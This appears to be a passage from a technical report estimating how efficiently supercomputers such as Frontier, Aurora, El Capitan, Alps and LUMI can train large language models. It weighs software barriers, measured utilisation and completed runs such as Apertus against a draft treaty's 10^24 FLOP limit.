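Some of these problems also occur on machines with Nvidia chips, so AMD's software is not the only cause. Perlmutter, a machine in California with Nvidia A100s, also uses Slingshot, and the replacement library sped up training of the smaller model there by 37% on 2,048 GPUs. *HPC operations*, a guide for the American supercomputer Derecho, warns that Nvidia's NCCL may hang or crash on Slingshot with its default settings. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports large variations in speed between runs on Perlmutter and Alps, both Nvidia machines, even when the researchers had reserved the whole system.

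On Meta's clusters, AMD's RCCL was at first half as fast as Nvidia's NCCL, but Zhang and colleagues brought it to within 10–15% of NCCL's speed. With Intel's oneCCL, Vooturi and colleagues found it faster to send every token to every GPU in a group than to send each token only to the GPUs that needed it, because oneCCL handled the first, more regular pattern much better.

### Parallel frameworks, start-up and checkpoints

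Training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and 12 for the optimizer state, which includes a 32-bit master copy of the parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 gigabytes. A GCD on Frontier and each half of an Aurora GPU have 64 gigabytes, so a parallel-training framework has to split the model.

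The leading frameworks, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, were developed on Nvidia hardware but also run on AMD's. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) describes tests of models with up to a trillion parameters, using the two frameworks together. By March 2025, OLCF's *Overview of AI Stack* (2025) gave users a short list of commands for installing DeepSpeed and related libraries. Vooturi and colleagues wrote their own framework, Optimus, for Aurora.

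Large jobs can also be slow to start. If thousands of processes load Python files from shared storage at once, the storage becomes a bottleneck, so OLCF advises users to copy the software to each node's own drive first. OLCF also warns against torchrun, PyTorch's usual launch program, because it can place all of a node's processes on the same CPU core. In OLCF's tests, this could slow a script from about 10 seconds to up to 10 minutes. On Aurora, jobs sometimes hung because every copy of the model was loading from storage at the same time. Vooturi and colleagues fixed this by loading the model once and broadcasting it over the network.

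PyTorch can save checkpoints on all three makers' chips, and the difficulty again comes from the rest of the machine. A job may fail while writing a checkpoint and ruin the file, so Optimus keeps two and always overwrites the older one. It also saves the weights alone, which take an eighth of the space of a full checkpoint, in case training goes wrong and the team has to go back further. Some faulty nodes on Aurora kept running but produced invalid numbers, which would have spread to the whole model. Optimus checks for such numbers and, if it finds any, stops the run and restarts it with a spare node.

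### Frontier's uneven links

A general-purpose training method can lose a lot of speed on a machine with a network like Frontier's. The two GCDs in one MI250X exchange data at 200 gigabytes per second. MI250Xs in the same node exchange data at 100 or 50 gigabytes per second, depending on the pair. The eight GCDs in a node share a connection to other nodes that runs at 100 gigabytes per second. In a typical server with eight Nvidia A100s, the GPUs exchange data at up to 600 gigabytes per second, and the server's connection to the outside runs at 200.

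ZeRO-3, a method from DeepSpeed, splits the weights, gradients and optimizer states evenly over all the GCDs in a run. This saves the most memory, but no GCD holds a complete layer, so the GCDs must gather the weights for the forward pass, gather them again for the backward pass, and then add up and redistribute the gradients. Each transfer is about as large as the model. With 20 billion parameters in 16 bits, that is 40 gigabytes, which takes a Frontier node at least 0.4 seconds to receive, or 1.2 seconds for all three transfers. At the best speed Yin and colleagues measured, a GCD needs about 3.2 seconds to process a text of 2,048 tokens with such a model. So even at full link speed, communication takes more than a third as long as computation. Some of the communication can happen while the chips compute, but RCCL doesn't reach full link speed.

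An improved version, ZeRO++, reduces the traffic between nodes to a quarter. It compresses the weights to 8 bits before sending them, keeps a second copy of them in every node for the backward pass, and compresses the gradients to 4 bits. The second copy takes up memory, so the largest model that fits on two Frontier nodes shrinks from about 68 billion parameters to 55 billion.

Xu, Shafi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning*, ported ZeRO++ to AMD chips and then matched the split to Frontier's links:

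1. The two GCDs of each MI250X hold a full set of weights between them. Gathering the weights uses only the fastest link, and takes the same time however many nodes the run has.
2. The eight GCDs of each node share the gradients, so the first round of adding up stays inside the node.
3. All the GCDs in the run share the optimizer states, which are the largest part and move least often.

Nodes still have to combine their gradients and exchange updated weights, but only once per training step. ZeRO-3 repeats its transfers for each small batch, and the GCDs may process several of these in a step.

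The team tested this on up to 384 GCDs. For a model with 20 billion parameters, ZeRO++ was up to 40.5% faster than ZeRO-3, and the three-level scheme was up to 70.7% faster than ZeRO++, or 2.4 times as fast as ZeRO-3. Compression could harm the model, but the training loss, a measure of the model's error, followed nearly the same curve as with ZeRO-3 for up to 14 billion tokens. This was a short test, as a full training run would use trillions of tokens.

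The tests used 48 nodes, or half a percent of Frontier. Singh and colleagues found that their library made little difference at 256 GCDs and a large one at 2,048, so the two remedies may well complement each other, though neither team tried them together. The three-level scheme also limits model size. Each GCD must hold about 1.75 bytes per parameter for weights and gradients, so its 64 gigabytes are full at roughly 36 billion parameters. A state could still break the draft treaty, because training a model of that size on about 4.6 trillion tokens takes 10²⁴ operations.

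### Is software the real barrier?

Software probably limits these machines more than their chips do. On identical hardware, the choice of communication library or partitioning scheme changed training speed by a factor of two to five, and some jobs did not run at all until someone found the right setting. A covert team could not openly ask AMD, Intel or HPE for help with a forbidden run.

But small teams have solved most of these problems. The studies by Yin, Xu, Singh and Vooturi have four to six authors each. None reports person-months, though Xu and colleagues say that porting ZeRO++ took "significant effort". Author counts also leave out the engineers at AMD and Intel who built the underlying software. For a machine whose maker already supports PyTorch, a reasonable guess is that five to ten specialists would need six months to a year to prepare a large training run. This guess doesn't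 cover China's Sunway and LineShine machines, which use neither CUDA nor ROCm.

Meta's project was much larger. Its paper has 58 authors, 12 of them from AMD, and appeared about two years after Meta began using AMD chips to run finished models. Meta now trains models on tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X chips. On ten of these models, the AMD chips averaged 101% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, ranging from 82% to 130%. The comparison somewhat favours AMD, because Meta limits its B200s to 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000. The ten models recommend content to users, and each was trained on at most 128 GPUs. Zhang and colleagues say they have optimized language-model training on more than 2,000 MI350Xs, but give no figures for it.

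The evidence from Aurora comes from language models, but the training runs were small. Vooturi and colleagues trained two models on 4 trillion tokens each, using 256 nodes. At six operations per parameter per token, each run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 3% of the draft treaty's limit. They also trained a model with 220 billion parameters on up to 1,024 nodes, a tenth of the machine, but for only 100 billion tokens.

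Porting is also getting easier. Meta has contributed its improvements to the open-source versions of PyTorch, Triton and ROCm, so other users of AMD chips can benefit without Meta's help. Its AI agents optimized more than 80% of the dozens of kernels they worked on, and cut development time by about a factor of ten. If that holds for language models on older chips, a covert program would need fewer specialists, and fewer people could reveal it. An analyst should therefore count the full peak speed of AMD and Intel machines in a country's total, but assume a delay of some months and lower utilisation.

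## Training speed measured on Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan

An analyst can estimate the lower utilisation from three kinds of published result. In a short speed test, a team times a few training steps. This shows how fast the chips and software can run when nothing goes wrong, but not whether anyone could sustain that speed for weeks. A scaling record is a speed test on as much of the machine as the team can get, usually with a model chosen to suit the hardware. It mainly shows how well the network performs at that scale. The third kind comes from the few teams that have trained models to completion. Dividing the operations such a model needed by the time it took gives an average speed that includes the slow periods. These runs are therefore the best guide to what a real project would achieve, although the ones completed on these machines are small.

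### The trillion-parameter test on Frontier

In 2023, a team mostly from Oak Ridge tested models with 22 billion, 175 billion and a trillion parameters on Frontier. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* reports speeds of 73.5, 69.2 and 61.2 teraflops per GCD, or 38.4%, 36.1% and 32.0% of the FP16 peak. The trillion-parameter result comes from only ten training steps. The researchers were studying speed and did not intend to train any model to completion.

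By their count, a trillion-parameter model takes up at least 14 terabytes during training, so a single copy needs the memory of more than 200 GCDs. The team divided the work in three ways:

1. Tensor parallelism splits the tables of weights within each layer. The eight GCDs of a node all work on the same layer and then add up their partial results. They must do this at every layer, so the team kept it inside the node, where the links are fastest.
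2. Pipeline parallelism splits the model by depth. The model has 128 layers, and each of 64 nodes holds two of them. The texts for one training step, called a batch, pass through the nodes in small portions, first forwards and then backwards.
3. Data parallelism, the usual method of giving each group of chips its own share of the data, adds more copies of the model. Each copy occupies 8 × 64 = 512 GCDs.

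The pipeline wastes some time because the last node is idle until the first portion arrives, and the first node waits for the portions to come back. With *p* stages and *m* portions, this idle time is about (*p* − 1)/*m* of the working time. The team gave each copy 1,600 portions, so the loss was 63/1,600, or about 4%.

Speed per GCD did not fall when the number of model copies rose from two to six, on 3,072 GCDs. But 3,072 GCDs are only 4% of Frontier. At the measured speed, they would need about 20 years to train the model on 20 trillion tokens, the example in the paper's abstract.

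The published percentages are probably too high to use as utilisation, because they count all the operations the hardware performed, including repeated work. To save memory, the GCDs discarded intermediate results and computed them again for the backward pass. This repeats the forward pass and raises the number of operations per parameter per token from about six to eight. The team says the hardware total agrees closely with the number of useful operations, but recomputation normally makes it a third larger. Without the repeated work, the three results would be about 29%, 27% and 24%.

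### AxoNN on three machines

A team led from the University of Maryland later tested a much larger part of Frontier with AxoNN, its open-source training framework. *Democratizing AI* reports that a model with 320 billion parameters ran on 32,768 GCDs, 43% of the machine, at 1.38 exaflops in BF16, which is 22% of peak. This was again a speed test, in which the team ran ten steps and averaged the speed of the last eight.

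AxoNN divides the work along four dimensions. Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying a table of data, with one row per token, by a table of weights. AxoNN arranges the GCDs in a three-dimensional grid, whose axes divide the tokens, the layer's inputs and the layer's outputs. Each GCD multiplies one block of data by one block of weights, and the GCDs that hold different parts of the inputs then add up their results. To save memory, the grid stores each weight only once and gathers the pieces just before a layer needs them. The fourth dimension is data parallelism between several of these grids. ZeRO-3 and Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism are special cases in which the grid extends along only one axis.

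A given number of GCDs can form many grids, and some are far slower than others. AxoNN predicts the communication time of each grid from the speed of the links, so the team only had to try the most promising ones. In a test on Perlmutter, nine of the ten grids predicted to be fastest were among the ten fastest when measured. On Frontier, choosing the grid this way improved speed by 13–45% over a simpler scheme. For a model with 80 billion parameters on 8,192 GCDs, communicating during computation then cut the time per step by another 22%.

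The team also found that one type of matrix multiplication in the largest model ran at 6% of the GCD's peak, while others reached 55%. After AxoNN switched to a faster kernel for it, computation time per step fell from 30.1 seconds to 13.2.

The results on Frontier were:

| GCDs | Parameters (billions) | Speed (petaflops) | Published share of peak | Share without recomputation (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
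| 512 | 5 | 40 | 41.1% | 31% |
| 4,096 | 40 | 296 | 37.6% | 28% |
| 8,192 | 80 | 571 | 36.3% | 27% |
| 16,384 | 160 | 1,020 | 32.4% | 24% |
| 32,768 | 320 | 1,381 | 22.0% | 17% |

The last column is necessary because AxoNN also recomputes intermediate results, and the published speeds evidently include this work. The team estimates that 8,192 GCDs would take 25.5 days to train the 80-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. At 571 petaflops, training would take 19 days if each parameter required six operations per token, and 26 days if it required eight, which is close to the team's estimate.

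On Perlmutter, AxoNN reached 49–62% of peak with 512 to 4,096 Nvidia A100s. On Alps, it reached 31% with 1,024 H100-generation GPUs and 23% with 6,144. These figures also include recomputation, so they should be reduced by a quarter.

Part of the difference comes from the chips. In a matrix multiplication on a single chip, an A100 reached 90% of its advertised peak and a Frontier GCD only 65%, so Frontier would fall well short of its peak even with a perfect network. The H100 reached 82%, so the low results on Alps must have another cause. Nodes on all three machines have four network connections of 25 gigabytes per second each. An Alps node has about 2.6 times the peak speed of a Frontier node, so its chips finish their share of the work sooner and then wait for a network connection that is no faster.

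### Why utilisation falls as a run grows

The AxoNN team increased the model's size with the number of GCDs, so that each GCD had about the same amount of arithmetic to do at every scale. Utilisation still fell by almost half, and the researchers attribute the sharp drop at the end to communication. Even in a small run, where Yin and colleagues trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 256 GCDs, communication took about 40% of the time under one scheme. Moving data between memory and chips took only about 5%.

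Training on more GCDs requires more exchanges between nodes, and simultaneous exchanges share the same connections. If each of a node's eight GCDs takes part in a separate exchange with other nodes, each exchange gets only an eighth of the node's bandwidth.

Teams could give the chips more work between exchanges by using a bigger batch, but too large a batch can make training diverge. The researchers who ran the trillion-parameter test knew of no open language model trained with a batch above 16 million tokens, or about 8,000 texts of 2,048 tokens each. Frontier has 76,832 GCDs, almost ten for every text in a batch of that size. If a run used the whole machine, several GCDs would have to share each text, so the model would have to be split more finely and the GCDs would have to communicate more.

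The pipeline would also be less efficient on all of Frontier. The machine could hold 150 copies of the trillion-parameter model. If they shared a batch of 8,000 texts, each copy would get about 53, and the idle time would be 63/53 of the working time, so the pipeline would stand idle for more than half of each step. Engineers could reduce the idle time with a different split or schedule, but the settings that worked on 3,072 GCDs would not work on the whole machine.

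Such a steep fall is avoidable. *Democratizing AI* also lists industrial speed tests, in which MegaScale reached 55% on 12,288 A100s and Google reached 45% on more than 50,000 of its own TPU chips. Google's test used a batch of 417 million tokens, far more than is normal for a language model. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% for the largest industrial training runs. Scientific machines tend to do worse because their designers chose the network for simulations.

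### Models trained to completion on Frontier

Completed runs give lower figures than the speed tests. *FORGE* (2023) describes a family of language models that Oak Ridge researchers trained on 257 billion tokens from more than 200 million scientific articles. The AxoNN team estimated from the paper's plots that the smallest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, ran at about 29% of peak on 2,048 GCDs.

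OLCF's *FORGE*, which turns the training into a benchmark for future machines, gives an average of 261,000 tokens per second on 128 nodes over the whole run of the largest model (22.4 billion parameters). At six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.5 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, or 18% of the nodes' peak. The run would take 11 days and use 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, about 3.5% of the limit in the draft treaty.

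An average like this is hard to inflate because it depends only on the model's size, the number of tokens and the training time. The same calculation raises doubts about the speeds reported for MatGPT, a set of models for materials science. Yin and colleagues report 80.5 teraflops per GCD for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 75.9 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one, around 40% of peak. They trained the models on 256 GCDs in 4.1 and 16.5 hours respectively. If each model read the 15 billion tokens of training text once, the GCDs averaged only about 40 teraflops, or 21% of peak. Two passes through the text would roughly account for the difference. But in a scaling test, the smaller model ran at just over 18 petaflops on 256 GCDs, or about 70 teraflops each, so the reported speeds look optimistic for a run of that size.

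These results date from 2023 and 2024, and Frontier's software has improved since. AxoNN ran on ROCm 5.7, two major versions behind the current one, and the new communication library and three-level partitioning scheme described earlier appeared only in 2025. A team starting today should therefore do somewhat better than FORGE did, at least on a run of similar size. Researchers have also used Frontier to train a language model with recurrent depth, which passes each text through the same layers many times. But no one appears to have published a complete language-model run on even a tenth of the machine, so any estimate of its performance on a very large run is still an extrapolation.

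### Aurora

The highest training speed published for any of the three machines comes from a weather model. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on four decades of global weather records, where each example is an image of about a million pixels. A version with 40 billion parameters ran on 10,080 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes at a sustained 10.21 exaflops, with nearly all the work in BF16. This figure covers the whole training loop, including loading the data and combining the gradients. A higher figure of 11.21 exaflops leaves out the gradients and the optimizer.

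Training of ORBIT, an earlier Oak Ridge weather model with 113 billion parameters, peaked at 1.6 exaflops. Oak Ridge followed it with ORBIT-2, another model for climate data.

Hatanpää and colleagues report a sustained speed of 38.4% of peak. They give each GPU a BF16 peak of 458 teraflops, but the sustained speed is 36.9% of that, so they must have used a slightly lower peak to calculate their percentage. At 458 teraflops per GPU, Aurora's total peak is about 29 exaflops, which is good evidence for the lower of the two earlier estimates.

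Recomputation does not seem to have inflated the result. The machine processed 50 images per second. At six operations per parameter and pixel, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, slightly more than the team reports.

At that speed, Aurora would reach the draft treaty's limit in 27 hours. The researchers project that training the 40-billion-parameter model on 3 million images would take about 15 hours on the 10,080 nodes, which would use somewhat more than half the limit. They trained AERIS models and tested the models' forecasts, but this full-machine run is only a projection.

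A language model would probably run more slowly than AERIS, which processed 1,960 images, or about 2 billion pixels, per step. If each pixel counts as a token, this batch is more than 100 times as large as the 16 million tokens mentioned above, so the chips had far more work to do between exchanges of data. AERIS also compares each pixel only with others in the same small window of the image, which let the team split the work with little extra communication.

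The other AERIS results show how much such choices matter. The 80-billion-parameter version reached 24% on 8,320 nodes with only 260 images per step. The smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached 21.6% on 1,920 nodes. In another test, the researchers quadrupled the number of nodes while keeping the batch at 140 images, and training became only about two and a half times as fast.

The team also ran a version with 26 billion parameters on LUMI, which has the same chips as Frontier, and reached 34.8% of peak on 1,008 nodes. This suggests that Frontier could exceed 30% on a well-suited model. On Aurora, the CPUs handled communication while the GPUs kept computing, but the team could not get this to work on LUMI, where the software hung or deadlocked.

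The best evidence for language models on Aurora comes from Vooturi and colleagues, who found that a model with 220 billion parameters kept about 90% of its speed per chip when they went from 32 nodes to 1,024. Most of the loss came before about 128 nodes, and efficiency then stayed level. This is encouraging for larger runs, but the batch grew with the number of nodes, which it could not do indefinitely. In their two completed runs, each half-GPU already had just one text of 2,048 tokens per step. On the whole machine, one text per half-GPU would make a batch of 261 million tokens. The paper gives neither the speed as a share of peak nor the length of the completed runs, so an analyst cannot calculate utilisation from it.

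Argonne also has a language-model project, AuroraGPT. Thakur's *AuroraGPT* lists general web text, computer code and several terabytes of scientific papers among the training data. Slides from May 2025, ALCF's *AuroraGPT* (2025), include a loss curve for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. A complete run of that size takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice as much as the largest FORGE model. Another talk, *AuroraGPT*, shows a 2024 scaling test in which MProt-DPO, a protein-design project, trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters on about 38,400 GPUs. That figure probably counts each half of a GPU separately, which would mean the test used 3,200 nodes. Neither set of slides is enough to estimate the utilisation of a complete language-model run.

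### El Capitan

No one appears to have published results from training a language model on El Capitan. The open results from the machine are simulations. For *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025), physicists had the full machine for six hours before Livermore moved it to classified work. They now use Tuolumne, a smaller unclassified sister machine. Livermore may well have trained models on El Capitan since then, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

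El Capitan's MI300A chips are suitable for training. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes training on a cluster of MI300Xs, which are close relatives of the MI300A. But each MI300X in that cluster has its own 400-gigabit-per-second network connection. El Capitan uses a 200-gigabit version of the Slingshot network, according to *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale* (2025). If each MI300A has one 200-gigabit connection, it gets half the network bandwidth of an MI300X in the cluster.

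Alps is probably a better comparison for El Capitan than Frontier is, though its chips come from Nvidia. Both El Capitan and Alps have four chips per node, each with a 16-bit peak of just under 1,000 teraflops, and both use Slingshot at the same speed per connection. Frontier's chips have the same connections but are less than half as fast, so its network can keep up with them more easily. Excluding recomputation, AxoNN reached about 23% of peak on 1,024 of Alps's GPUs and 18% on 6,144. El Capitan has 45,000 chips, so its share could be lower on a very large run. It also reached a much smaller share of its peak than Frontier on HPL-MxP, which suggests that its low-precision hardware is harder to use fully.

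### Utilisation ranges

For estimates of language-model training, these ranges seem defensible:

| Machine | Utilisation | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Useful speed of the whole machine (exaflops) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 15–30% | 14.7 | 2.2–4.4 | completed models at 18% and about 21%; speed tests at 17–31% without recomputation |
| Aurora | 15–35% | about 29 | 4.4–10 | AERIS at 22–38%; for language models, only scaling efficiency |
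| El Capitan | 10–25% | 44 | 4.4–11 | similarity to Alps; no published training run |

Frontier has the strongest evidence, and 20% is a reasonable single figure for it. The upper part of its range suits runs on up to about 1,000 nodes with current software, and the lower part runs on half the machine or more. Aurora's range starts below the AERIS results because a language model would have a much smaller batch. That range applies only to a peak of 29 exaflops. Intel's specification makes the peak 53 exaflops, for which the equivalent range is 8–19%. Using the original range with Intel's peak would make the estimate almost twice as high as the measurements support. El Capitan's range is inferred from another machine, and a single published training run could change it considerably.

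## Training on Europe's supercomputers: Alps, JUPITER, Isambard-AI and LUMI

The language model Apertus was trained on Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer in Lugano, using about six times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. None of the complete language-model runs described earlier came near that limit. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with CSCS, the centre that runs Alps, and the three have published unusually full accounts of what the run required.

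Alps, Germany's JUPITER and Britain's Isambard-AI differ from older scientific machines mainly in using Nvidia's GH200 chip, which has FP8 hardware and runs CUDA. A team can therefore start from Nvidia's ready-made packages and skip most of the porting that Frontier and Aurora needed. LUMI, in Finland, instead uses the same AMD chips and the same kind of network as Frontier.

### The GH200 node and the networks

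The GH200's 72-core CPU sits in the same package as its GPU. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) lists the bandwidth between the two as 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 32 to 64 in older servers. This lets a program use the CPU's memory almost as an extension of the GPU's. On JUPITER, each GPU has 96 gigabytes of its own memory and each CPU has another 120. At 16 bytes per parameter, the GPU's memory alone can hold a model with only 6 billion parameters.

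Older methods of moving part of the model to the CPU left the GPU idle for 40–50% of each step while the CPU updated the parameters. Lian and colleagues let the CPU start its updates early and check them afterwards. This made training up to 2.5 times as fast as with the older methods, and a single GH200 could train a model with 25 billion parameters. The technique reduces the number of chips needed to hold a model, but training it still takes as many operations.

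On Alps and JUPITER, each node has four GH200s. Any two GPUs in a node can exchange data at 150 gigabytes per second in each direction, while each GPU's connection to other nodes runs at 25. The networks come from different makers:

- Alps uses HPE's Slingshot in a layout called Dragonfly, which divides the nodes into groups and links the groups directly, so that data pass through few switches on the way.
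- JUPITER uses Nvidia's InfiniBand in a variant of the same layout. It has 25 groups of up to 240 nodes, with 30 direct links between each pair of groups.
- Isambard-AI, in Bristol, uses Slingshot and the same type of HPE node as Alps. Lian and colleagues credit it with plans for over 5,000 GH200 nodes, but this must refer to chips, since the machine has 5,448 of them in about 1,360 nodes.
- LUMI's Slingshot network has 24 groups of 124 nodes.

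Whether GH200 chips are connected by Alps's network or JUPITER's seems to make little difference. Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, found no consistent advantage for either. Their benchmark performs the data exchanges of a training run but replaces the computation with pauses of a calculated length. With the methods for splitting large models, communication generally took 30–50% of the time on the supercomputers. The true share is probably lower, because the pauses are calculated as if chips computed as fast as their specifications allow. On one LUMI node, real training with PyTorch took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark.

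The benchmark is also a reason for caution about very large runs on JUPITER, where efficiency fell to around 75% for several methods. One job spread over 17 groups did noticeably worse than a similar job within three. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) modelled the effect of network speed using recordings of jobs on up to 4,096 GPUs. In their model, the speed of Llama 70B depends mainly on bandwidth. Apertus is about the same size, so the connections between nodes probably slowed it too.

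### Apertus: the size of the run

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens from over 1,800 languages. The larger model started on 2,048 chips with a batch of 8.4 million tokens. After 4.4 trillion tokens, the team doubled both the chip count and the batch size, so most of the run used 4,096 chips, or 38% of Alps. That percentage uses the team's count of 10,752 GH200s, which is 3% more than the TOP500 core count implies. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that pre-training of both models lasted from March to early August 2025, and that the larger one took roughly three months.

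By the rule from the first section, the larger model needed

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The technical report gives 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% more. The team calculated this with a script that counts each type of operation separately. Repeating the calculation from the model's dimensions gives the same total. Nearly all of the extra 7% comes from comparing tokens with each other, which the rule leaves out. Either figure is about a sixth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The smaller model needed about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule, so it would have been legal under the draft treaty, although it was trained on just as much text.

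On 4,096 chips, the larger model processed 723 tokens per second per chip. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 304 teraflops per chip, or 31% of the GH200's 16-bit peak (33% by the team's own count of operations). AxoNN, the training framework from the previous section, reached 18–23% on Alps without recomputation. The 10–25% range for El Capitan is based partly on those AxoNN results, so it may be too low. However, no one has shown that El Capitan's AMD software can do as well.

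Processing 15 trillion tokens at 723 per second per chip takes 5.8 million chip-hours, which agrees with the "around 6 million" in the technical report. That figure excludes failures, downtime, loading the model and the slow early part of the run. Without these overheads, the computation would take 59 days on 4,096 chips, but the team estimates that a repeat would realistically take 90. This comes to 8.8 million chip-hours and lowers utilisation over the whole period to 20%. The report's estimate of 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity also assumes 90 days, since 6 million chip-hours at its figure of 560 watts per chip would use only 3.4 gigawatt-hours.

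An analyst should therefore use about 30% when counting only the time the chips spend training, and about 20% when counting all calendar time. The original run seems to have done somewhat better than 20%. With half the chips for the first 4.4 trillion tokens, it needed about 76 days of computation at full speed and finished in roughly three months.

Smaller runs on the same chip reach higher utilisation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39–42% for models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on 80 and 160 GH200s. Similarly, when the Apertus team went from 32 chips to 4,096 and kept the batch at 16.8 million tokens, each chip ran at about 80% of its 32-chip speed, so the 32-chip run must have reached about 38% utilisation.

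About halfway through training the smaller model, the team switched the main matrix multiplications to FP8, which raised speed from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per chip. This 26% gain was far below the doubling that peak speeds suggest, partly because the rest of the work did not get faster. After about 300 billion more tokens, the model's error rose sharply, so the team went back to the last good version and continued in BF16. Some of the same researchers later trained more stably in FP8 by changing the order of steps inside the model. For a team that has mastered FP8, raising a 16-bit estimate by a quarter therefore seems more realistic than doubling it.

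### Keeping the run going

CUDA saved the team from porting its software, but it did not prevent trouble. Early runs varied widely in speed and often had to restart. The main faults that CSCS and its suppliers found were:

| Fault | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Other users' jobs slowed the shared disks | Speed varied between identical runs | Moved training data to flash storage |
| Nvidia's driver moved data between CPU and GPU memory automatically and flooded some CPU cores with interrupts | Unpredictable slowdowns | Turned the feature off |
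| Linux stored copies of files in GPU memory and did not clear them | Jobs ran out of memory | Cleared the copies before each job; rejected nodes with less than 90% of GPU memory free |
| A timing bug in the Linux kernel | Nodes crashed during long jobs | Patched Nvidia's driver |
| Mismatched versions of the network software | Unstable communication, slow restarts | Fixed a tested set of versions |
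| Control messages got stuck behind other network traffic | Communication slowed on many nodes | Gave the messages a different traffic class |
| A bug in Nvidia's compiler library | Large jobs almost always crashed at the start | Built a software package with a newer version |
| Thousands of processes shared one store of compiled kernels | Occasional crashes | Kept a separate store in each node's memory |

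Several of these faults did little harm in small jobs. Coles and colleagues describe a clear case from a later stage, when the team refined the finished model with reinforcement learning. Programs on the same node sometimes picked the same network port at random, which stopped the job. This happened about 0.6% of the time at small scale but about 78% on 256 nodes, roughly as expected if every node carried the same small risk.

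Failures continued even after the repairs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the expected time between them at a few hours, which over three months would mean several hundred interruptions. The run saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. At full speed this was every 24 minutes, so a failure cost about 12 minutes of work on average, plus the restart. The team says it chose the interval with the Young–Daly formula:

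interval = √(2 × time lost per checkpoint × time between failures)

With a few seconds lost per checkpoint and a few hours between failures, the formula gives roughly 4 to 11 minutes between checkpoints. So either those round figures are somewhat off or the team saved less often than the formula recommends. The difference has little effect on the total.

The batch queue also interrupted training. CSCS raised the time limit on jobs to 48 hours and set aside a partition for large jobs, with spare nodes in case some failed. Each job queued the next one as soon as it was running properly, and saved a last checkpoint a few minutes before its time ran out. The model trained very smoothly. Its error became an invalid number only once, probably because of a hardware fault, and the team repeated that stretch from a checkpoint.

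Other changes sped up training. It depends more on fast arithmetic than on fast memory, so CSCS shifted some of each chip's power from the memory to the cores. The team combined many small exchanges of data into fewer large ones, divided the pipeline differently so that more of its stages could work at once, and rewrote one of the model's kernels to run about 20% faster. The smaller model caused new storage problems because, even on fewer nodes, it read text faster than the larger one.

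### Runs on JUPITER, Isambard-AI and LUMI

JUPITER has more than twice as many chips as Alps. In November 2025 it became the first exascale machine outside the United States on the TOP500, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025). But the published training runs on it so far seem small. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) describes small reference language models trained on several machines, including JUPITER and its prototype. On hundreds of H100-generation GPUs, training ran at 320 to 395 teraflops per GPU, or 32–40% of peak, for all but the smallest model.

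The largest JUPITER project with a published compute total may be a set of models that learned the fine structure of the human brain from images. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) reports 316,000 chip-hours and 9.4 × 10²² FLOP for all the models together, using 64 to 256 chips at a time. The batch sizes and step counts imply about 61 trillion tokens, four times as many as for Apertus, but each token is a small image patch, and the models had well under a billion parameters.

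Dividing the operations by the chip-hours gives a utilisation of only 8%. It was probably this low because the researchers used plain data parallelism, with a full copy of the model on every chip, and never increased the batch of 2,048 images. On 256 chips, each chip processed just eight images before exchanging results with all the others. When Raffi and colleagues tested this method with one of the same model designs, communication often took more than 70% of the time at the larger scales. So even on a modern Nvidia machine, an analyst cannot assume 30% utilisation without knowing what kind of model is being trained.

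No large training run on Isambard-AI seems to have been published with its chip count, token count and GPU-hours. The machine could certainly support one, since it has more chips than Apertus used and, at 20% utilisation, could repeat the larger Apertus run in a little over two months.

LUMI has a longer record in language models. The Finnish company Silo AI and researchers at the University of Turku trained Poro, with 34 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using 512 MI250Xs. They then trained Viking, whose largest version has 33 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens using 1,024 MI250Xs. The Latvian company Tilde later trained TildeOpen, with 30 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens using 768 MI250Xs. The GPU-hours for these three models in the table below are estimates that assume 20% utilisation, the single figure suggested earlier for Frontier.

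| Run | Machine | Chips | Tokens (trillions) | GPU-hours | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Alps | 2,048, then 4,096 | 15 | about 6 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 8B | Alps | – | 15 | about 0.6 million, calculated | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Viking 33B | LUMI | 1,024 | 2 | about 1.4 million, estimated | 4.0 × 10²³ |
| TildeOpen 30B | LUMI | 768 | about 2 | about 1.3 million, estimated | 3.6 × 10²³ |
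| Poro 34B | LUMI | 512 | 1 | about 0.7 million, estimated | 2.0 × 10²³ |
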